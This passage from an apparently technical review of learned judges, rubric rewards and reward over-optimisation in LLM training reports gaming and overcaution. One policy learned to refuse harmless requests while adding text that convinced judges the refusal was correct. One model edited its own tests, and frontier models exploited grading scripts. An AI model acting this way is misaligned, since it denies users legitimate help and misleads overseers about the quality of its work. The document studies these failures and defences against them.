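| Criteria added up, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

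Training with ordinary rubrics halved appropriateness but raised coverage, the score that researchers usually publish. The resulting policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text. The policy trained with protocol-level rubrics wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

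Scale AI's researchers attribute such reversals to what rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to how the points are combined. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so adding up the points causes part of the loss. But even training with the full method leaves the model 17 points below the untrained one. The trained model's answers are still about three times as long, because extra material can earn points in another group.

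The evidence for the new method's finer details is weaker. In medicine, a single overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tried, worked equally well. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The full method had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

Under simple addition, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The rise is consistent with human readers mostly preferring the stories and articles of trained models. Motwani and colleagues' ordinary rubric training avoided the collapse in medicine, perhaps because their criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics.

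Developers can check whether a reward is exploitable before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Under simple addition, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Protocol-level rubrics reduced the gain from naming an item to 2.2 points. They also took off 5.8 points for recommending an unnecessary, risky test, which simple addition had not penalised.

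### Quality rises, then falls

Researchers knew before rubrics became common that training against a reward model first improves a policy and then makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They simulated human labelling by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked its score from the large model, which they called the gold score.

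They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, using the same kind of divergence as DeepSeek-V4's distillation loss. The gold score $R$ followed one formula when they picked the best of $n$ answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

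The constant $\alpha$ controls the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it held for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could train against them for longer before it got worse. More preference data also helped. Larger policies gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance.

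Random error alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it. With independent Gaussian noise as variable as quality, each extra point of reward would still raise quality by half a point. Quality falls only if the reward model makes systematic mistakes that the policy can find.

Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also found that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the distance a policy moves and the amount of preference data as two separate budgets.

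Rubric rewards show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model on a harder version of HealthBench. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

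### Do judges that reason follow the same curve?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with language models as judges. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Some predicted the score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

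When the judges gave a score directly, every policy's score from its training judge rose, but its score from the gold judge eventually fell. Most policies eventually got the maximum score from their training judge. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

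When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse harmless requests and to add text that convinced the judge that refusing was correct. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge accepted the refusals even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on the creative writing prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. That put the policy just behind OpenAI's o3.

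The rising gold score is therefore not evidence that reasoning judges escape over-optimisation. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning, produced the usual rise and fall, as Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge of stories did. At 4 billion parameters, their agreement with the gold judge was less than a point below that of the judges trained to imitate it. A plausible explanation is that imitation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so answers that got undeserved high scores from the imitating judge also got them from the gold judge.

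Nobody has reported such a trick in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, whose developers also published Arena-Hard scores, but a high score from a model judge cannot rule one out.

### What each defence fixes

| Defence | What it fixed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Short training | The late decline, if the developer can find the peak | Damage in the first steps |
| KL penalty | Little beyond what stopping early would fix | Exploits, whenever the policy is free enough to learn |
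| Stronger judge | Most misapplied criteria | Omissions, and tricks that also fool strong judges |
| Held-out judges | Undetected exploits of one judge | Mistakes that judges share |
| Rubric dropout | Part of the late decline | Most of the decline |
| Grouped criteria with vetoes | About a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine | Trade-offs between groups |
| Refreshed rubrics | Criteria that no longer separate answers | Unknown effect on exploitation |
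| Human audits | Tricks that fool every model judge in a test | High cost, and errors that readers miss |

Good evidence supports keeping training short, but no particular number of steps is safe. DeepSeek stopped R1's preference training after 400 steps, having seen its Codeforces performance fall in a longer run. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model that showed no improvement for about 400 steps, so a test of that length would have revealed nothing wrong. Within a few hundred more steps, the share of its factual answers that a judge marked as correct jumped from about 5 to 95 per cent.

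The training judge's score usually rises until the end of training, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Scale AI's researchers found a signal that takes less compute than a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are for the same policy without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, it can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

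A developer can also drop one reward partway through training and keep the rest. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, dropping the citation reward once it stopped contributing produced a better result on the legal task than keeping it throughout.

The usual KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model but not in which direction, and in the experiments it was not enough to prevent exploitation. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues could not prevent exploitation with it, and in *Copying Is Not Grounding* it moved the policy to another shortcut. In the medical experiment with protocol-level rubrics, a strong enough penalty restored appropriateness, but only because the policy had almost stopped learning.

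Stronger judges have the best evidence of any defence against misapplied criteria. They also reduced the damage from incomplete rubrics. The loss in overall quality, as judged without the rubric, fell from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But stronger judges are expensive, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy measured before training is also an incomplete guide to choosing a judge. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkers of medical claims as rewards. Whether a policy could learn from a checker depended on how the checker's outputs were spread during training, not on its accuracy on a test set. StepFun did not report whether MetaRM, its check on a judge's reasoning, reduced exploitation.

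Held-out judges can reveal that a policy is exploiting the training judge, but they do not prevent it. Their weakness is that judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), four judges graded answers to factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61 to 88 per cent of cases, but when that judge accepted a correct answer, most of the others rejected it in 16 to 36 per cent of cases. The overlap may be different when judges accept wrong answers. Still, the judges that preferred machine-written paper sections to the experts' originals also shared a bias, as did the judges that accepted the false refusals.

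Judges can also disagree so much that a developer learns little from them. Without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's science answers in 90 per cent of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1 per cent.

At each training step, rubric dropout removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of a prompt's criteria from the reward and scores all the answers in a group on the same shortened list. On average, this scales every answer's lead or deficit by the same factor, but it adds more noise to a lead that depends on a single criterion than to one spread over several. Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead, one because of a single heavy criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The policy therefore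 gets a less reliable signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from broad improvement.

Late in training, from step 400 to 600, dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score for the answers from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Without dropout, the science score peaked at 67.5, so a developer who could find the best checkpoint would gain more by stopping there. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and no people graded the answers.

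Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 per cent of the time. Keeping or removing them as a block raises that to 50 per cent, and this version did better in both subjects at every model size.

Refreshed rubrics are harder to assess, because the comparison of fixed and evolving criteria for DR Tulu did not measure how much the policy exploited its judge. In the dropout experiments, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differ most scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The criteria that best separate answers may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu's method of selecting criteria could carry the same risk, although the new criteria it adds to penalise bad habits may offset it.

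In the case of the false refusals, human auditors read roughly 100 answers and found a trick that the other checks had missed and that had fooled two strong judges. People are also stricter than model judges about medical content. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, a model judge gave GPT-5-Mini's answers 80 per cent and human assessors gave them 58 per cent. Across 600 answers, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and physicians' scores was 0.53, which is too low for the judge to replace the physicians.

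Researchers disagree about how easily a policy can learn to fool people. An earlier study concluded that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead their evaluators. *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans* re-examines that study and finds that in one task, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples included too little of a story to answer the question about it. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. With a newer model and minor fixes, the reward hacking disappeared, though the model still learned little of use. This weakens the earlier conclusion but doesn't show that people are hard to fool. Some failures are obvious to anyone, such as a refusal to write a harmless essay, but a physician needs time to find a wrong dose in a fluent answer of 10,000 characters.

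## Can training do without a learned judge?

If training uses no learned judge, the policy has none to exploit. DeepSeek kept reward models out of R1's reasoning training for this reason, and most of the tasks in Xiaomi's main run for MiMo-V2.6 were still coding tasks. On this view, learned judges are a stopgap that developers use where nobody has found a better reward yet and will drop one task at a time.

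Researchers have tried four alternatives to relying solely on a learned judge: giving the judge a reference answer, rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, redesigning the task so that a program can check it, and training on checkable tasks in the hope that the skills carry over. The first three work for some tasks, but they need either a reference answer or a task that can be made checkable, and a request for a story or for advice may not provide either.

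### Giving the judge a reference answer

Training with a reference answer still needs a judge, but the judge model only has to decide whether two texts agree, instead of looking for the first mistake in a long solution.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, measured how often a simple rule would be enough to check an answer. Only 60.3 per cent of its mathematics problems had a single numeric answer that a rule could match. For exam questions from 48 college subjects, the figure was 45.4 per cent.

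They collected 160,000 yes-or-no verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and taught a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. This judge sees the question, the reference and the last line of the response. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with either the judge or a rule as the reward, on growing amounts of data:

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, judge | College subjects, rule | College subjects, judge |
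|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The judge clearly outperformed the rule, but the rule was a weak baseline. It accepted a response if the response contained the reference text. Reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, so a correct response in different words would usually fail. When references were short, a policy could pass by mentioning several candidate answers. This might explain why the scores fell as training went on, though the researchers don't explain the fall. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the tests, although its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

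StepFun compared a judge with a better rule, an open-source program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. Over 450 training steps on science and mathematics tasks, policies trained with the judge did 2.0 per cent better on average than those trained with the program. Even this gain may not come purely from recognising paraphrases, because StepFun also told the judge to reject solutions with errors in the reasoning.

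Why is the gain so small? Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show that rules and models tend to make opposite mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If such errors are random, they shrink the learning signal by the factor

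$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers accepted and $\rho^{-}$ the share of correct answers rejected. Here $J$ is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model. Rules do much worse outside mathematics. On general science questions, they recognised only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers.

A judge's mistakes do more harm when the policy can trigger them at will than when they are random, and a reference answer doesn't rule out such mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a single colon as a response, and a training run in which 94 per cent of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". So a reference-based judge extends training to more questions, but it still needs the same defences as other judges.

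### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the reference

A developer who has reference answers can also drop the judge and ask the policy itself how probable the reference is. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. It works in three steps:

1. The policy reads question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$.
2. A program puts the reference answer $y^{*}$ where the policy's own answer would go.
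3. The policy's probability for that answer, $\pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x, z)$, becomes the reward for the reasoning.

If only one string is correct, this is the ordinary exact-match reward with some of the luck taken out. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected exact-match reward is

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^{*}] = \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time after a particular piece of reasoning. An exact matcher gives a reward of 1 on some attempts and 0 on others, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. VeriFree's update also makes the reference answer more probable, but weights this by the same reward. If the reasoning leads to "7 apples" when the reference answer is "6", the reward is low, so the update does little to make "6" more probable.

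On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 59.8 before training, 65.9 after training with a model as verifier and 67.2 after training with VeriFree. VeriFree led by 0.5 points at 4 billion parameters and trailed by 0.1 at 1.7 billion. The two methods scored about the same overall, though the verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters. VeriFree, however, doesn't need a second model in memory.

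Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. Longer answers are harder to reward this way. If the policy gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. A longer answer can also be worded correctly in many ways, but the reward is based on only one of them.

*RLPR* (2025) avoids the first problem by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. But most tokens in a long answer are easy or hard to predict regardless of the policy's reasoning. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of six tokens out of 300 from 0.3 to 0.8. The average rises by 0.01, and small fluctuations in the other 294 tokens can hide that increase.

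Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, found this on a task where a model revises a scientific paragraph in response to reviewers. One attempt worked out what to change and another gave up, yet a plain average preferred the one that gave up. Their reward gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between attempts:

$$r_i = \sum_{j} w_j \; \text{clip}\big(\pi(y_j \mid q, c_i, y_{<j})\big), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega \sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega \sigma_k}}$$

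Here $q$ is the request, $c_i$ is the reasoning in attempt $i$, $y_j$ is token $j$ of the reference, and $\sigma_j$ measures how much the policy's certainty about that token varies across the attempts. The constant $\omega$ sets the weight given to this variation, and clipping limits the influence of tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

This reward never looks at the answer that a user would read. It scores how well the reasoning predicts somebody else's answer. In training, the policy sometimes stopped revising paragraphs at all and still received high rewards. The researchers therefore added rubric gates. A frozen copy of the starting model writes yes-or-no criteria for each request and checks the policy's final answers against them. The policy learns from a group of attempts only if

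- at least one attempt meets each criterion, and
- every attempt in the top quarter by reward meets at least 60 per cent of the criteria.

So the researchers reintroduced a learned judge, but only to decide which groups count. Limiting it to that role seems to help. When they added the same judgments to the reward as a score, results got worse and the policy again stopped revising.

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical answers | Contract review | Financial questions |
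|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Evolving rubrics, as in DR Tulu | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 | – |
| Weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Weighted probability with gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| Full method, which also filters the training questions | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

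The first two columns are win rates over the starting model, the third is an F1 score and the fourth is accuracy. Xu and colleagues label the two averages VeriFree and RLPR. VeriFree's own reward is the probability of the whole answer, so the row with that label is not quite a test of the method.

On financial questions, which have short answers, the full method came within 0.6 points of training with a reward for correct answers. On paragraph revision, the gates alone added 3.8 points to the win rate. Probability can therefore replace the judge almost completely for short answers but only partly for long ones. The method also needs a reference of reasonable quality for every request, and the researchers say it does not apply to creative writing.

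### Redesigning the task for a program

Some tasks need a learned judge only because of how people pose them. For example, a program can check a proof if it is written in Lean.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) uses Lean to train on mathematics without an answer key. The policy attempts a problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. If the system can prove in Lean that the candidate is right, it rewards the attempts that gave it. Otherwise those attempts lose reward, and the rest gain or lose reward depending on how many others gave the same answer.

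Suppose eight attempts give the answer 12 five times, 10 twice and 7 once. If the proof of 12 succeeds, the attempts that gave 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it fails, the attempts that gave 10 get the highest reward. The proof check stops training from rewarding a common mistake, but a proof attempt can also fail when 12 is correct, and training then favours a wrong answer. Even so, Chen and colleagues report single-try accuracy comparable to training with the real answers.

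The weak point is the translation into Lean. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers automatically before proving them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 per cent were correct.

For agents that act in software, a program can inspect the result. If a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to Friday, the program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent phrased its messages. This is a strength, but it also means an agent could earn the reward by changing the right booking without mentioning the fee.

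Programs of this kind are harder to fool than a model, but they can still be fooled. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, 13 frontier models exploited scripts that grade tool use, at rates between 0 and 22.3 per cent. A persistent attacker also found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5 per cent of sampled software tasks. If a policy can edit its own tests, the checker may stop measuring anything. One small model learned to edit its tests in 99.9 per cent of attempts, while its real success rate was 1.2 per cent.

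Redesign has the best prospects where people care about the outcome more than the text, as they do with a flight booking.

### Relying on transfer

Learning to reason carefully about mathematics may also make a model better at giving advice and writing essays. If so, developers could train only on tasks that a program can check, and the model would still improve at the others.

There is good evidence of transfer between tasks with right answers. Zhou and colleagues removed all the mathematics from their training data, and the policy still improved on mathematics tests. Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and report competitive results on code generation and general benchmarks.

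Direct measurements on open-ended tasks are rare, and the clearest come from R1. In the stage that used only rule-based rewards, its AlpacaEval score rose slightly and its Arena-Hard score fell, so the two benchmarks show no consistent gain. R1-Zero's weak AlpacaEval score shows that rule-based rewards alone did not teach it to answer ordinary requests well. This is not evidence that the training did harm, because the chat model that scored higher had also learned from examples of good replies.

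Qwen3-32B scored high on Arena-Hard before its general reinforcement learning, but the score cannot be attributed to transfer from checkable rewards because the model had already learned to imitate long worked solutions.

Transfer can also be negative. Gupta and Joshi describe a small Llama model whose score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after it was trained on mathematics with a faulty checker. None of these experiments included human comparisons of essays or advice from before and after such training, so they don't show that transfer can replace a learned judge for those tasks.

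### Bringing a judge into mathematics

DeepSeek added a learned judge to mathematics, the field where automatic checkers had worked best, while some researchers were trying to remove judges from open-ended tasks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and final answers can't be used to grade proofs, which R1's training had left out. Models trained on final answers also often accepted proofs with obvious gaps.

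DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those that were sound but had small errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. DeepSeek then trained a grader to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score without seeing a reference solution. If the grader's output was in a valid format, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the grader's score and $s$ is the expert's.

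This reward has a hole in it. The grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians rate the grader's critiques and trained a second grader on the ratings. It checks whether the errors in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. The first grader's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

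where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second grader's rating. The average rating of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second grader supplied those ratings too, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. StepFun's MetaRM has the same purpose for general preferences, but DeepSeek's check is on firmer ground, since an error in a proof is something one can point to.

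The policy has to write a proof and then grade it. Its reward, if the format is valid, is

$$R = 0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high if the policy's score for its own proof is close to the grader's and its self-critique is sound. With full marks for the self-critique, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
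|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When no attempt in a group solves a problem, the policy can still earn reward by admitting that its proof fails. A final-answer checker would give all those attempts zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. DeepSeek had the first grader examine each new proof many times and the second grader check every complaint. A proof received the lowest score the first grader had given it if enough complaints held up, and a 1 if none did. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure.

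The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score that year was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the judgment of the grader used to train the model. This makes them better evidence for a learned judge than almost anything available for writing.

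These results don't show how much the judge contributed during training. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times before it began up to 16 rounds of revision. DeepSeek does not report the same search with a model trained only on final answers. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, so a judge was not the only way to reach this level.

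### What makes a judge removable

| Task | Reference answer | Short answer | Observable outcome | Experts agree | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the deficiency that causes scurvy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probability of the reference |
| Moving a flight booking | Not needed | – | Yes | Yes | Program that inspects the database |
| Revising a paragraph for reviewers | Yes | No | No | Partly | Weighted probability, with a judge as gate |
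| Proving a theorem in prose | Sometimes | No | Only after translation into Lean | Mostly | Trained proof grader, or Lean |
| Writing a short story | No | No | No | Often not | Learned judge |

A learned judge is least necessary when the task has an observable outcome, because a program can check the outcome and ignore the wording of the response. A reference answer can replace the judge only if it is short. If the reference is long, the policy can predict it well and still write something useless, so somebody has to read what the policy wrote.

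When experts agree, a learned judge is easier to train and its mistakes are easier to find, but training still needs one. Mathematicians can usually settle whether an alleged gap in a proof is real, so DeepSeek could train one model to check another's criticisms of proofs. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues often disagreed, and readers may never settle whether a story's ending feels rushed. The tasks that still need a judge are therefore often the ones where its quality is hardest to assess.

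## Does the return of learned judges mean that oversight research has regained influence?

Oversight research has regained some influence, most clearly at OpenAI, where methods and people moved directly from it into the training of reasoning models. Other developers' judges are based partly on oversight research and partly on the tests that companies use to compare chatbots, and they became practical largely because language models got better at judging.

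Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. The claim that learned judges have brought it back rests on four premises:

1. Many important tasks have no automatic checker.
2. Training a model on those tasks requires a learned judge.
3. Today's judges descend from oversight research.
4. Without that research, the judges would have come later or been worse.

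The first premise is the safest. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made it the starting point of a research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observing that games come with a score but answering emails or running a business does not. Developers can still spend most of a training run on tasks that have checkers, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6.

The second premise is too strong as worded. A model can learn to write or give advice by imitating good examples, and DR Tulu gained more from imitating GPT-5 than from all its reinforcement learning. But somebody has to produce the examples, and a model that only imitates has no signal for improving on them. Nobody has yet shown a reward for stories and open-ended advice that works without a learned judge, so it is fairer to call the judge useful than required.

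### From video clips to written rules

Most parts of a modern judge appeared in papers about supervising AI before anyone used them on reasoning models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and its predictions became the reward. People judged less than 1 per cent of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

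The researchers said they wanted to use reinforcement learning where nobody can write down the goal, and to address the worry that AI systems pursue objectives that differ from what people value. They also ran into reward hacking, where the policy could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward, and found that collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

Leike and colleagues turned the experiment into a general plan, which they called reward modelling. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. The second assumption is an older description of the generation–verification gap.

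They also proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people cannot judge directly. Developers first train assistants on simpler tasks that people can judge, and the assistants then help people evaluate a more capable agent. Someone judging a long medical report, for example, might use one assistant to check the citations and another to summarise the patient's history. Repeating the process is meant to extend human judgement to harder and harder work.

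Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simple form of this help in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to critique summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in the summaries. A single model learned to answer a question, decide whether an answer had flaws, describe a flaw and decide whether a critique was valid. DeepSeekMath-V2 later divided much the same tasks among its proof writer and two graders.

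Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, went further and let a model replace people as the judge of harm. Anthropic's method has two stages:

1. A model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers according to written principles and revises them. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revisions.
2. The resulting model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. A scalar reward model learns from these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

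About ten principles replaced the human labels for harm. In tests, crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained with such labels. The first motive Bai and colleagues list is using AI to help supervise other AI, but they also wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading questions, and a faster way to change its objectives.

In the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, the principles influence the policy only through the scalar model's training labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) lets rules influence the policy without passing through such labels. Human labels had caused problems at OpenAI. For example, when ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which would not help anyone in another country.

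The researchers split a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. For response $c$ to prompt $p$, a language model estimates the probability $\phi_i(p, c)$ that proposition $i$ is true. (Some features combine several of these probabilities.) The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p, c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p, c) + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(p, c)$$

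where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ to synthetic responses whose correct order follows from the rules. If the policy calls for a refusal, a polite one should rank above a judgmental one, and both should rank above an answer that complies.

This is close to the rubric reward that Gunjal and colleagues published a year later, except that they set the weights by hand. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training only for helpfulness. So the method clearly beat the human labels, which had probably made the model refuse too often, but it improved only slightly on having no safety rewards.

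| Work | What it contributed | Similar feature in later training |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A reward model that learns from comparisons | Scalar models for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 |
| Saunders and colleagues | Written critiques, and a check on whether they are valid | Generative reward models; DeepSeekMath-V2's two graders |
| Bai and colleagues | Preference labels that a model derives from written principles | DeepSeek-V3's feedback on its own open-ended answers |
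| Mu and colleagues | Yes-or-no criteria scored directly during reinforcement learning | Rubric graders |

### The other line of descent, through evaluation

Similar features do not prove that learned judges came from oversight research, because researchers who wanted to test chatbots faced much the same problem of grading open-ended answers cheaply. From 2023, they increasingly asked language models to do it. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues trace the idea of a rubric to educational testing and conclude that work on evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety converged on explicit criteria largely independently.

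In their classification, early tests such as MT-Bench (2023) ask a model judge for one overall verdict, while OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores an answer on many small criteria that it either meets or fails. Developers have since used both kinds of test in training, so some of the judges used there derive at least partly from benchmarks. DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to label R1's preference pairs, and several groups trained policies on HealthBench's criteria or on criteria derived from them.

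Judging by the dates, oversight research has a stronger claim than the word "independently" suggests. Chen and colleagues include rule-based rewards, which came a year before HealthBench, among the systems with yes-or-no criteria. They also describe explicit criteria before 2024 as mainly a tool for evaluation, but one of their examples is Constitutional AI, whose principles Anthropic used for training.

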